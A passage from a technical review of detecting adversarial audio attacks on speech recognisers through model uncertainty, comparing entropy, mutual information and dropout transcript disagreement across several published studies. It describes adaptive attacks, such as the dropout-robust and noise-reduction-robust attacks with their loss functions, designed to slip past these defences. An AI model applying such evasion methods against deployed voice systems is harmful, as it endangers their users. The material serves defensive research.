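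They then tried a more realistic task, telling cats from dogs with a large pre-trained network and 20 dropout passes per image. The negative class consisted of benign images with and without random noise. Against the weaker setting of the iterative attack, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.728 and entropy had an AUROC of 0.071. Against a one-step attack, which changed the label in only 56% of cases, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.557, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

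Smith and Gal conclude that only mutual information was useful, but entropy's AUROC of 0.071 means that attacked images almost always had lower entropy than benign ones. A detector that flagged low entropy would have scored 0.929, well above mutual information. However, the defender would have to know in advance whether attacks raise or lower entropy, and Feinman and colleagues had just shown that the direction can change with the number of steps in the attack.

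The experiment did not include variance. Based on the derivation above, Smith and Gal prefer mutual information because it has a clear meaning, while variance works to the extent that it approximates mutual information. They expected the two to follow similar trends, but the speech results of Malinin and Gales suggest that they can differ considerably when probabilities are small.

### From time steps to one score per recording

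Unlike an image classifier, which outputs one distribution per image, a recogniser outputs dozens or hundreds per recording, so a detector has to reduce the resulting values to one number. Däubener and colleagues took the maximum entropy over all time steps. Pizarro and colleagues tried the mean, median, maximum and minimum, and they call the earlier paper's measure the mean entropy, although that paper describes a maximum. The difference between mean and maximum matters when an attack affects only part of a recording.

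In this example, two seconds of speech at 50 frames per second gives 100 frames. Each undisturbed frame has the entropy of the clear sound, 0.112, and each frame disturbed by an attack has the entropy of the conflicting draws, 0.857. An attack that changes one word may disturb only ten frames, while one that produces a whole new sentence may disturb sixty. For comparison, a benign recording may contain a single ambiguous frame with an entropy of 0.943.

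| Recording of 100 frames | Mean | Maximum | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, all frames clear | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Benign, one ambiguous frame | 0.120 | 0.943 | 0.112 |
| Attacked, 10 frames disturbed | 0.186 | 0.857 | 0.112 |
| Attacked, 60 frames disturbed | 0.559 | 0.857 | 0.857 |

The maximum catches the short attack but gives a higher score to the benign recording with one ambiguous frame. It also tends to grow with the length of the recording, since more frames mean more chances of an extreme value. The median is robust to the ambiguous frame but misses any attack on fewer than half of the frames. The mean registers both attacks in proportion to their length, so a short attack in a long recording would barely change it. Pauses also dilute the mean if the recogniser is confident about silence. The minimum is useful only if an attack raises or lowers the value in nearly every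 frame.

There is also a theoretical argument for using the mean. The ideal score would be the entropy of the distribution over complete transcripts, but a vocabulary of $K$ tokens allows $K^L$ transcripts of length $L$, far too many to enumerate. By the chain rule, this entropy is a sum of step-wise entropies, each averaged over the possible beginnings of the transcript. Malinin and Gales estimate this total from the few transcripts that the decoder considers and divide by their length, because long sentences would otherwise seem more uncertain than short ones. With a single transcript, the estimate is the mean of the step-wise entropies. However, the argument concerns uncertainty about the whole sentence, and an attacker may need to change only one word.

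The measures above compare draws for the same time step. A detector can also measure the divergence between successive time steps of a single draw, or count the words that differ between complete transcripts from different draws. Neither method requires the formulas for sampled token distributions.

### The Gaussian detector

The last step is to decide which scores are suspicious. Däubener and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the scores of 1,000 benign recordings that they had kept aside for the purpose. Pizarro and colleagues used the same kind of detector. If the benign scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a recording with score $s$ has the density

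$$\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\left(-\frac{(s-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and the detector flags it if this value is below a threshold. The defender needs no attacked recordings for this, which avoids the weakness of a detector trained on known attacks.

The density depends only on the distance between $s$ and $\mu$, so the detector flags scores that are too low as well as too high. Suppose the benign scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A false positive rate of 1% then corresponds to cut-offs 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, at 0.04 and 0.56. The detector would flag an attack with a score of 0.70, and also one with a score of 0.02, where the recognizer is unusually confident. Real scores may not be normal, because entropy cannot fall below zero and a maximum over many frames will often have a long tail towards high values.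 The defender should therefore set the threshold by counting false alarms on benign recordings.

This changes what a low AUROC means. With a one-sided threshold, as in the cats-and-dogs experiment, a value below 0.5 means that attacked inputs tend to score lower than benign ones, whereas with a Gaussian detector it means that their scores tend to lie closer to the benign mean than benign scores do. If every attacked recording in the example scored exactly 0.31, a tenth of a standard deviation from the mean, only about 8% of benign recordings would lie closer, and the AUROC would be 0.08. Several of the disagreement measures in the digit recogniser also had AUROCs below 0.5, though not as low as this. Reversing the rule is impractical because the detector would then reject the most typical benign recordings first.

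Detecting overconfident attacks also depends on benign scores being well above zero. If the mean in the example were 0.20 instead of 0.30, the lower cut-off would be −0.06, which no score can reach. The detector would then flag only high scores, and an attack that made the recogniser completely certain would pass. This problem is especially likely with mutual information, variance and KL divergence, because a good recogniser's draws nearly always agree on clear benign speech, so benign scores are already close to zero.

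## A digit recogniser with four kinds of network

In a 2020 Interspeech paper, Däubener and colleagues directly compared the four measures on attacked speech. Their recogniser handled only the digits from 0 to 9, and they described the work as a proof of concept. Later studies used large vocabularies. Pizarro and colleagues applied entropy to seven full recognisers in 2023, and *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as part of a defence. This section focuses on the digit study because it ran the same attack against an ordinary network, a deep ensemble, a dropout network and a Bayesian network. Its results show how much a measure can depend on the network that supplies the draws.

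### The recogniser and its four networks

Däubener and colleagues trained a hybrid recogniser on about 8,000 utterances from TIDIGITS, a dataset of spoken digit strings. For each frame, the network receives 13 coefficients that summarise the frequencies in the sound, along with their first and second derivatives, which describe how the coefficients change over time. It has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and an output layer of 95 units, one for each state of the hidden Markov model. A Viterbi decoder, which searches for the most probable path through the states, turns the frame-by-frame probabilities into digits. The coefficients are calculated within the network, so an attacker can compute gradients back to the waveform.

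The four versions differ in how many outputs they produce for the same recording. All recognise benign digits well. Word accuracy in this table is one minus the word error rate, measured on 1,000 benign utterances.

| Network | Draws per recording | Word accuracy on benign speech |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1 | 0.991 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 0.994 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100 | 0.973 |
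| Bayesian neural network | 5 | 0.981 |

The ensemble made the fewest mistakes. Dropout got 2.7% of the words wrong, three times as many as the feed-forward network, and needed 100 passes to do even that well. When training the dropout network, Däubener and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten sub-networks for each example, because otherwise they saw no increase in resistance to attacks.

### The attack and the detector

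The attacker knows the recogniser and all its weights, computes the attack in advance and does not try to evade the detector. The target is a random string of one to five digits. A forced aligner, a program that matches a text to a recording, finds the best fit between these digits and the original audio. If the speaker said "three seven" and the target is "nine one four", the aligner determines which frames should become "nine", which "one" and which "four". This gives every frame a target state. PGD then changes the waveform step by step so that the network's output moves towards those states. The attack is therefore targeted, unlike the PGD attack that Pizarro and colleagues used.

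Däubener and colleagues limited the perturbation to 0.05 in the main test and 0.02 in a second one. If the audio samples lay between −1 and 1, as is usual, these limits are 26 and 34 decibels below the loudest possible sample. The researchers report no signal-to-noise ratio or listening test, so it is hard to judge how audible the noise was or to compare it with the attacks on larger recognisers.

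Däubener and colleagues fitted a Gaussian detector to 1,000 benign utterances for each combination of network and measure, then tested it on 1,000 benign and 1,000 attacked utterances. Their entropy score is the maximum over time, so the digit results do not directly support using mean entropy, as Pizarro and colleagues and the 2026 paper do.

### Entropy is reliable and disagreement is not

The table combines the published AUROCs for both perturbation limits. A feed-forward network gives only one draw, so entropy is the only measure available.

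| Network | Perturbation limit | Variance | Averaged KL divergence | Mutual information | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0.05 | – | – | – | 0.989 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.02 | – | – | – | 0.997 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.05 | 0.455 | 0.892 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.02 | 0.461 | 0.624 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.05 | 0.637 | 0.443 | 0.498 | 0.978 |
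| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.02 | 0.937 | 0.578 | 0.411 | 0.991 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.05 | 0.667 | 0.777 | 0.794 | 0.988 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.02 | 0.489 | 0.448 | 0.462 | 0.998 |

Entropy detects the attacks well on all four networks. Its AUROC ranges from 0.978, for the dropout network at the larger perturbation limit, to 0.998, for the Bayesian network at the smaller limit. The feed-forward network needs only one pass per recording, and its AUROC is within 0.001 of the best entropy result at each limit. A defender who relies on entropy therefore gains almost nothing here by training five networks or running one network 100 times.

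Mutual information detects attacks very well on the ensemble, but this result does not extend to the dropout and Bayesian networks. On the ensemble, at a limit of 0.05, its AUROC is 0.993, against 0.990 for entropy. The two are practically equal, because the standard error of an AUROC near 0.99 is about 0.002 with 1,000 recordings in each group. On the dropout network, mutual information is no better than guessing (0.498). On the Bayesian network, it has some value at the larger limit, with an AUROC of 0.794, but falls to 0.462 at the smaller one.

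When the perturbation shrinks, the detection score for variance rises from 0.637 to 0.937 on the dropout network but falls from 0.667 to 0.489 on the Bayesian network. On the ensemble, it stays slightly below 0.5 at both perturbation limits, although mutual information separates the same recordings almost perfectly.

That last result is odd, because variance is the leading term of mutual information. The ensemble's members might disagree mainly about unlikely states, to which variance gives little weight. But this does not explain the dropout network at the smaller limit, where variance does well and mutual information fails. The gaps could also arise if the measures were combined across states or over time in different ways. Däubener and colleagues define variance for a single output unit and do not explain how they combined the values for 95 states, or whether they took the maximum over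 time as they did for entropy.

Averaged KL divergence always performs much worse than entropy. Its best result is 0.892, on the ensemble at the larger limit, and it drops to 0.624 at the smaller limit.

The ranking is the reverse of Smith and Gal's result on images of cats and dogs. They suspected that many of the benign photographs were ambiguous to their classifier. Spoken digits are much less ambiguous, at least for a recogniser that gets 99% of them right. Entropy on benign recordings should therefore be low and fairly uniform, which makes any increase easy to see. This would also fit Malinin and Gales's result on unattacked speech, where plain entropy did as well as the measures that need an ensemble.

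### Why the smaller perturbation was easier to detect

Däubener and colleagues ran the second test because they thought smaller perturbations might be harder to detect, but entropy detected them better on all four networks. On the feed-forward network, its AUROC rose from 0.989 to 0.997, which means that the share of pairs in which a benign recording looked more suspicious than an attacked one fell from 1.1% to 0.3%. On the Bayesian network, that share fell from 1.2% to 0.2%. The differences are small, but most are too large to be sampling error.

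The entropy may fall again because a larger limit lets PGD push some frames into confident predictions of the target state. Under a small limit, many frames may remain between the original state and the target, with probability divided between the two. Feinman and colleagues saw a similar effect in images when an attack continued well past the first misclassification.

The smaller perturbation also made the attacks weaker. Accuracy on the attacker's text rose with the perturbation limit up to about 0.04 and then levelled off, so at 0.02 the recogniser output fewer of the target digits. An incomplete attack could leave the recogniser's output uncertain and so be easier to detect. The result therefore does not show that a quiet attack that fully succeeds would be easier to detect than a loud one.

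### Possible reasons for the erratic disagreement scores

Däubener and colleagues did not investigate why the disagreement measures varied so much, so the explanations here are conjecture. One possible cause is the number of draws. Five random sets of weights give only a rough estimate of how widely a Bayesian network's predictions spread, and a new set would give a different score. This may have hurt the Bayesian network, but it cannot be the main cause overall, because mutual information performed worst for dropout, which had 100 draws, and best for the ensemble, which had five.

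The size of the networks may matter more. Switching off random neurons in a layer of only 100 can remove a good part of what the network has learned. The sub-networks may then disagree even about ordinary digits, so an attack increases their disagreement only a little. The dropout network's higher error rate and its need for 100 passes are consistent with this. Each member of an ensemble is a complete network that learned to recognise digits, so the members should mostly agree on clear speech, and their disagreement can increase more when an attack disturbs it.

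The dropout and Bayesian draws may also have disagreed too little under attack. In *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models*, Pape, Däubener and colleagues (2023) tracked how much the draws of several image classifiers differed during training. The variance of the predictions rose and then fell below 0.002 in dropout and Bayesian networks, but grew in deep ensembles. They link this to earlier findings that ensemble members settle on different solutions, while a Bayesian network often stays near a single one. If the same happened in the digit recogniser, all the dropout draws could have made the same mistake.

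The image study is only indirect evidence, because it used large pre-trained networks and unattacked images. Readers would need to see both sets of scores to tell whether there was too much disagreement on benign speech or too little on attacked speech, but Däubener and colleagues published a histogram only for the entropy of the feed-forward network.

The Gaussian detector could have lowered the AUROC further. If the benign scores are very uneven, attacked recordings can lie closer to the benign mean than benign recordings do, which gives an AUROC below 0.5 even when the attack raises the score. Suppose 90% of benign recordings have a mutual information of 0.02, and the other 10%, which contain an unclear digit, have 0.30. The fitted normal distribution then has a mean of 0.048 and a standard deviation of 0.084. The table shows the results if every attacked recording has the same score.

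| Score of the attacked recordings | AUROC if high scores are suspicious | AUROC of the Gaussian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At 0.06, the attacked recordings have three times the usual benign score but lie only 0.012 from the mean. Every benign recording lies further away, so the Gaussian detector ranks all the benign recordings as more suspicious than the attacked ones. At 0.10, the attacked recordings lie further from the mean than typical benign ones, so the problem disappears.

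Real scores would be less extreme, but the example shows how a modest change in the attack can turn a useless detector into a good one or the reverse. This might have happened to dropout variance and to the Bayesian network's mutual information. It would also explain why the AUROCs were low even though the authors remarked that all their networks tended to be more uncertain under attack. Entropy would not have this problem if attacks raised it far above nearly all the benign scores.

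The table shows that disagreement combined with a Gaussian detector is unreliable on these networks, but it does not establish that the disagreement itself carried no information. A one-sided threshold would have been a simple way to check.

### The sampled networks were harder to attack

The attack also worked less well on the ensemble, dropout and Bayesian networks than on the feed-forward network. Däubener and colleagues attacked 100 utterances per network at each of several perturbation limits up to 0.1. At limits of 0.05 and above, word accuracy on the attacker's text reached 0.4 to 0.7 for the first three networks and was almost 50% higher for the feed-forward network.

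Word accuracy understates how often the attacker failed, because a command usually needs all its words. If errors in different digits were independent, all three digits of a target would be correct about a third of the time at an accuracy of 0.7, and about 6% of the time at 0.4. Sampling made it harder for the attacker to impose a chosen text, but it did not preserve the speaker's own words, since accuracy on the original text fell equally for all four networks.

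Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, later explained the general effect with geometry. An attacker computes a perturbation for one set of sampled weights, and the defender then classifies the result with another set. The direction that leads to a mistake fastest differs between the two. For a classifier that is roughly linear near the input, the perturbation has to be longer than

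$$r = \frac{m}{\lVert g \rVert \cos \alpha},$$

where $m$ is the lead of the correct class over its rival, $g$ is the gradient of that lead, and $\alpha$ is the angle between the attacker's direction and the shortest way to the decision boundary. If the attacker knows the exact weights in use, $\alpha$ can be zero. At 60 degrees the attacker needs twice as long a perturbation, and at 90 degrees or more no length is enough.

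In their experiments on images, networks whose predictions varied more between draws were harder to attack. The number of draws the defender took made almost no difference. One Bayesian network classified 35.8% of the attacked images correctly with one draw and 36.5% with 100. By this account, using 100 passes in the digit recogniser did not in itself make dropout safer than the Bayesian network, which used five.

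This explanation fits the ensemble less well. Its five sets of weights never change, so an attacker who knows them can compute the gradient of the same average the defender uses. The attacker can also run the ensemble in advance and keep only the recordings that work. With dropout or sampled weights, a recording that worked in the attacker's test may fail when the defender makes a new random draw.

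*Adv-BNN*, a 2018 paper about training Bayesian networks on attacked images, concluded that a Bayesian network without this training ["has no defense functionality"]. The digit recogniser seemed to resist attacks even though it had no such training.

In *Comment on Adv-BNN* (2019), Zimmermann pointed out that a network can appear robust simply because the attack on it is poor.

The digit study contains a hint of this. Accuracy on the attacker's text stopped rising at a noise limit of about 0.04, although the attacker could use up to 0.1. A higher limit should normally help, so something else was probably limiting the attack. A better optimiser might have brought the results for the sampled networks closer to those for the feed-forward one.

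### Failed attacks in the test set

The low success rate also affects the detection results, because many of the 1,000 attacked utterances did not produce the attacker's text. Flagging these still counts as a correct detection, although they are less dangerous and may be easier to flag.

Smith and Gal checked for this in their image experiment by removing the failed attacks. The AUROC of mutual information hardly changed, from 0.728 to 0.733, for an iterative attack that succeeded in 90% of cases. It fell from 0.557 to 0.497 for a one-step attack that succeeded in only 56%, so the slight advantage over guessing had come from the failed attacks. Däubener and colleagues don't report separate results for successful attacks.

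Failed attacks probably do not fully explain entropy's success, because entropy still had an AUROC of 0.989 at the larger limit on the feed-forward network, where the attack worked best. It is unclear whether the same is true for the sampled networks. In particular, the ensemble's AUROC of 0.993 with mutual information may be different if only successful attacks are counted.

### Why the attacker used one draw per gradient

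When a network's output depends on random draws, so does its gradient. An attacker can compute each step from one draw or average the gradient over several, which should give a more reliable direction. Zimmermann found that averaging lowered the accuracy under attack of the Bayesian image classifier from *Adv-BNN* from 37.6% to 30.3%, and from 21.1% to 8.6% with twice the perturbation. An ordinary network with the same kind of training scored 30.6% and 10.8% at the two perturbation sizes, so averaging removed the Bayesian network's apparent advantage.

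Däubener and colleagues knew of this result but found the opposite in preliminary experiments on digits, for which they give no figures. Averaging over several draws weakened the attack, and the recogniser was more likely to return the original text. They therefore used one draw per gradient to test the detector against the stronger attack.

They attribute this to the Viterbi decoder, which image classifiers do not have. It favours sequences of states that are consistent over time, so changing individual frames is not enough if the path as a whole still fits the original digits better. The decoder may contribute, but it does not alone explain why a less noisy gradient should weaken the attack. The feed-forward recogniser also uses a decoder and its gradient involves no sampling, yet it was the easiest of the four to attack.

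Another possibility is that the gradients shrank. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) reports that the gradients of Bayesian image classifiers became smaller as the researchers averaged over more draws from the posterior. An attack that follows very small gradients may make little progress. It is unknown whether this happened in the digit recogniser.

Using one draw per step also weakens an iterative attack less than it might seem to, because the attack draws new weights at each step and so averages over many draws, as Däubener and Fischer note. In their own image experiments, however, taking more draws per gradient made attacks stronger, including PGD with 100 steps. The digit result is therefore an exception that nobody has explained convincingly, and the resistance of the sampled networks depends partly on it.

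### How far the digit results reach

A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 could, in the worst case, miss every attack at a false positive rate of 1% and catch all of them just above it. An AUROC of 0.998 guarantees that the detector catches at least about 80% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The real curves are probably far better than these worst cases, but Däubener and colleagues report no detection rate at a fixed threshold, and at the larger perturbation limit none of the entropy results exceeds an AUROC of 0.990.

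The benign test recordings were digit strings of the same kind as the training data. The experiment included no added background noise, so it cannot show whether entropy distinguishes an attack from the noise of a bad microphone or a passing lorry.

All the attacks used one method, targeted PGD, at two perturbation limits. A Carlini-Wagner attack might produce a different pattern of uncertainty. The attacks also were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker with the access assumed here could have added entropy to the loss, because it is a smooth function of the network's output.

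Digits are also an easy case for the defender, because a recogniser for ten words rarely has to choose between similar alternatives. One with a large vocabulary often has to handle names, homophones and indistinct word endings, so its entropy on benign speech should be higher and more varied, and the gap to attacked speech narrower. Däubener and colleagues proposed testing on a large vocabulary, where they expected the four kinds of network to differ more clearly than on digits.

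## Disagreement between transcripts under dropout

Däubener and colleagues tested their measures only on digits. At the same conference, Interspeech in October 2020, Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin presented a detector for a system that transcribes full English sentences (*Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty*). The detector also uses Monte Carlo dropout, but it compares the finished transcripts instead of the probabilities used to produce them.

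The idea came from the fact that attackers usually compute a perturbation with dropout switched off, as it is in normal use. When Jayashankar and colleagues switched dropout on, attacked recordings tended to come out as wrong or garbled sentences. In *System and Method for Detecting Adversarial Attacks*, a patent application for the same method, Le Roux, Jayashankar and Moulin (2021) explain that benign speech should suffer less because training with dropout prepares the network for missing neurons and for the natural variation in speech. This training does not prepare the network for a perturbation fitted to one exact set of weights.

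### Why probabilities are awkward to compare

The variance measure that Feinman and colleagues used on images needs draws of equal length, which an image classifier always provides. A CTC recogniser outputs more probabilities for longer recordings. As a baseline, Jayashankar and colleagues joined all the distributions from each pass into one vector, computed the variance across passes and divided it by the length of the recording.

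The baseline can be calculated for CTC, but it responds to differences that do not affect the text. Suppose three frames read "a a b" in one pass and "a b b" in another. Both collapse to "ab", but if the network is nearly certain in every frame, the squared distance between the two middle distributions is almost 2. This is the largest value possible, so a letter that appears one frame late counts as much as a wrong letter.

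The calculation fails with an attention decoder because one pass may produce nine tokens and another eleven. In addition, the probabilities come only from the network, while the transcript depends on every component of the system, including any language model.

Comparing transcripts solves these problems but discards information. If the probability of the correct letter falls from 0.99 to 0.60 and it is still the most likely letter, the transcript stays the same and the detector misses the change. Dropout therefore has to disturb the network enough to change letters, which makes the dropout rate an important setting.

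### From 50 transcripts to a decision

The detector processes a recording in five steps.

1. It runs the recogniser 50 times with dropout on and keeps the 50 transcripts.
2. It computes the edit distance between every two transcripts. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. From "kitten" to "sitting" it is 3.
3. It picks the transcript with the smallest average distance to all the others, called the medoid.
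4. It counts how many transcripts lie at distance 0, 1, 2 and so on from the medoid.
5. It summarises this histogram in four numbers, its first four moments, and passes them to a classifier.

The medoid replaces the mean, which does not exist for text: nobody can average "call" and "tell". For transcripts $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and edit distance $d$, the medoid is

$$\tilde{y} = \arg\min_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} d(y, y_i),$$

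and the share of transcripts at distance $c$ from it is

$$P(c) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{d(\tilde{y}, y_i) = c\}.$$

The first moment of $P$ is the mean distance and the second is the variance. The third moment shows whether a few transcripts lie much further out than the rest, and the fourth gives still more weight to such outliers.

The classifier is a linear support vector machine. It multiplies each moment by a weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Training chooses the weights and threshold that give the widest margin between benign and attacked examples. If the detector accepts a recording, the system can output the transcript from a pass without dropout, so the detector does not make the transcripts of accepted recordings worse.

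### An example with five transcripts

Suppose a speaker says "call mum", and an attacker alters a copy of the recording so that the recogniser outputs "open door". Five dropout passes on the attacked copy might give "open door", "open dor", "oben dor", "pen for" and "ten or". The table lists the edit distances between them.

| | open door | open dor | oben dor | pen for | ten or | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
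| open door | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| open dor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| oben dor | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| pen for | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| ten or | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

The medoid is "open dor". Its distances to the transcripts, including itself, are 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 7. The medoid differs from the attacker's exact text, but this does not matter because the detector does not use the target.

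The benign recording might give "call mum" four times and "call mom" once, for distances of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. On a worse run, the fifth pass might output only "a", which is seven deletions from "call mum". The next table compares the three cases, with the higher moments taken around the mean.

| Recording | Distances | Mean | Variance | Third moment | Fourth moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
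| Benign, one failed pass | 0, 0, 0, 0, 7 | 1.4 | 7.84 | 32.9 | 199.8 |
| Attacked | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1.4 | 1.04 | 0.29 | 2.12 |

The higher moments distinguish the attack from the benign recording with one failed pass, even though the mean alone does not. The attack spreads the transcripts out, while the failed pass leaves four identical transcripts and one outlier.

### The recogniser and the attacks

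Jayashankar and colleagues used Mozilla's DeepSpeech, the CTC recogniser that Carlini and Wagner had attacked two years earlier. They chose 500 random clips, averaging about five seconds, from CommonVoice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers. For each attack they made an adversarial version of every clip, always with the target transcript "okay google unlock phone and delete files". They trained on 70% of the data and tested on the rest.

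Two of the attacks were new. The dropout-robust attack is adaptive, since it assumes that the attacker knows about the dropout defence. It minimises

$$\ell(x+\delta, \hat{y}) + \beta\, \ell_{p}(x+\delta, \hat{y}),$$

where $\ell$ is the CTC loss for the target text $\hat{y}$ with dropout off, and $\ell_p$ is the same loss with dropout on at rate $p$. The weight $\beta$ was 1, and a limit on the peak amplitude kept the perturbation quiet. The attacker cannot follow a gradient through edit distances, which change in whole steps. The second loss gets around this, because passes that all output the target text also agree with each other.

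Jayashankar and colleagues developed the noise-reduction-robust attack after noticing that ordinary noise reduction often removed a Carlini-Wagner perturbation completely. They replaced the dropout term with the loss after spectral subtraction, a classic method that estimates the spectrum of the background noise and subtracts it. The resulting recordings survived spectral subtraction and, to a fair degree, another noise-reduction algorithm that the attack had not used. Their attempt to make the same perturbation robust to dropout as well did not converge in a reasonable time.

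The other attacks were the plain Carlini-Wagner attack, Qin and colleagues' psychoacoustic attack adapted to DeepSpeech, and an urban sound attack. The last applies the Carlini-Wagner method to recordings of car horns, construction work or rustling leaves, which contain no speech.

Unlike the Gaussian detector, this one needs attacked recordings for training. Jayashankar and colleagues trained it on the dropout-robust attack, which they expected to be the hardest to detect, and used the same classifier against the other attacks on speech. They trained a separate classifier for urban sounds. Transcripts of benign street noise under dropout lacked the distribution of distances typical of benign speech, so a classifier trained on speech might misclassify them. A deployed system would have to identify the type of recording before choosing a classifier.

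### Choosing the dropout rate

DeepSpeech's developers trained it with a dropout rate of 0.05, so each neuron in the affected layers had a 5% chance of being switched off. Jayashankar and colleagues tried several rates for the detector. At 0.04 or below, the histograms for benign and Carlini-Wagner recordings looked much the same. They differed clearly at 0.05, but the classifier reached only 76.7% accuracy on the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 96.5% at a rate of 0.1.

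As the dropout rate used to compute the dropout-robust attack rose above 0.05, the recogniser output the target sentence less often, and at 0.1 a successful attack was nearly impossible. In their talk slides, Jayashankar and colleagues suggest that this is because the network had only been trained at 0.05. They therefore set the detector's rate to 0.1 and the attack's to 0.05.

This is a sensible choice for the defender, but it limits what the test can show about adaptive attackers. The dropout-robust attack is designed to withstand only half the dropout that the detector applies. The researchers could not compute a working attack at 0.1, but this may be due to their optimiser rather than a real barrier, and later researchers tried other ways of attacking uncertainty detectors. The dropout-robust attack also targets the transcripts under dropout without using the classifier's weights or threshold,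 which a fully informed attacker would know.

A high dropout rate also has a drawback for the defender. At 0.1, twice the rate used in training, transcripts of benign speech should also vary more. At a much higher rate they would probably become as garbled as those of attacked recordings, and the detector would again be unable to tell the two apart.

### Results

The next table compares the four-moment classifier on transcripts with the baseline, which applies a single threshold to the variance of the probabilities. Both use a dropout rate of 0.1.

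| Attack | Transcripts, accuracy | Transcripts, AUROC | Probabilities, accuracy | Probabilities, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.5% | 0.92 | 83.3% | 0.85 |
| Dropout-robust | 88.5% | 0.95 | 82.5% | 0.83 |
| Noise-reduction-robust | 88.5% | 0.93 | 75.5% | 0.84 |
| Psychoacoustic | 92.0% | 0.95 | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Urban sounds | 93.9% | 0.94 | 90.4% | 0.91 |

The transcript detector is more accurate on every attack, by about 13 percentage points on the Carlini-Wagner and noise-reduction-robust attacks but by only one point on the psychoacoustic attack. As expected, the detector still works when the noise is hidden from human listeners, because it doesn't measure how audible the noise is.

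Part of the lead comes from the classifier. Thresholding a single number computed from the transcript distances still gave 96.5% accuracy on the Carlini-Wagner attack and 92.0% on the psychoacoustic one. Accuracy fell to 81.0% on the dropout-robust attack and 79.0% on urban sounds, both below the baseline. The additional moments evidently matter most when an attack produces fairly consistent transcripts. Giving the support vector machine the whole histogram instead of four moments did not help, and accuracy was between 83% and 88% on all five attacks, perhaps because the training set was too small for that many inputs.

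A classifier using four moments of the *probability* distances had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98, close to those for transcripts and higher on urban sounds. However, its accuracy was only 53.3% on the noise-reduction-robust attack. Training on a different attack cannot fully explain this, because accuracy was also only 68.0% on the dropout-robust attack, which the classifier was trained on. It ranked recordings well but had its threshold in the wrong place, so the probabilities contained more usable information than the accuracies suggest.

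Jayashankar and colleagues also ran two smaller tests. In the first, they attacked 20 longer recordings from LibriSpeech, and the detector made no mistakes. With only 20 recordings, that result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. In the second, a version trained on Carlini-Wagner examples caught all the universal perturbations that another research group had published on its website. Each universal perturbation is a single noise that disrupts the transcripts of many recordings. These perturbations were the only untargeted attack in the study. It did not test untargeted PGD, the genetic attack or Kenansville, and every targeted attack was a variant of the Carlini-Wagner method with the same 41-character target sentence. It is unclear how well the learned threshold would suit a short target such as "open door", which leaves less room for edits.

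### The accuracies and AUROCs do not fit together

Among the five attacks, the transcript detector has its highest accuracy but its lowest AUROC on the Carlini-Wagner attack. These two figures contradict each other if the test set contains equal numbers of benign and attacked recordings, though a difference in ranking alone would not be a contradiction.

In that case, an accuracy of 96.5% means that the true positive rate $t$ and the false positive rate $f$ satisfy

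$$\frac{t + (1 - f)}{2} = 0.965, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t + (1-f) = 1.93.$$

The true positive rate never falls as the false positive rate rises, so the ROC curve stays at or above $t$ to the right of $f$, and the area under it is at least $t(1-f)$. Since $t$ and $1-f$ sum to 1.93 and neither can exceed 1, their product is smallest when one is 1 and the other is 0.93. The AUROC must therefore be at least 0.93, but the reported value is 0.92.

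The gap is small for this classifier but much larger for the simple threshold on transcript distances, which has the same accuracy, 96.5%, and a reported AUROC of only 0.82. An unbalanced test set could explain these figures only if it had about four recordings of one kind for every one of the other, but the paper describes one attacked version of each clip per attack. Two other details point to a problem with the numbers. When applied to the probabilities, a simple threshold and a decision tree have identical AUROCs in all six test conditions, although their accuracies differ by up to 18 points. The test set also appears to contain 300 recordings, made up of 30% of the 500 clips and one attacked version of each. An accuracy of 96.5% is impossible on 300 recordings, because 289 correct answers give 96.3% and 290 give 96.7%.

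The researchers may have used different test sets for different figures, averaged several runs or copied a row by mistake. The finding that transcripts disagree more under attack still holds, but a difference of a few points between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

The paper also gives no false positive rates. If the classes were balanced after all, the Carlini-Wagner result would mean a false positive rate of at most 7%. The same classifier, tested on the same benign clips and the dropout-robust attack, was 88.5% accurate, so its false positive and false negative rates would add up to 23%. It would therefore have missed at least 16% of those attacks.

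### The comparison with entropy

The digit study by Däubener and colleagues appeared while Jayashankar and colleagues' paper was under review. It found entropy far more reliable than the variance of the probabilities, a measure similar to the baseline here. Jayashankar and colleagues responded with a preliminary comparison on their own data.

| Attack | Transcripts, accuracy | Entropy, accuracy | Transcripts, AUROC | Entropy, AUROC |
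|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.5% | 90.5% | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Dropout-robust | 88.5% | 88.0% | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The difference of half a percentage point in accuracy on the dropout-robust attack amounts to one or two recordings, so only the Carlini-Wagner accuracy result is evidence that transcripts work better. Their AUROCs are higher on both attacks, subject to the reservations above.

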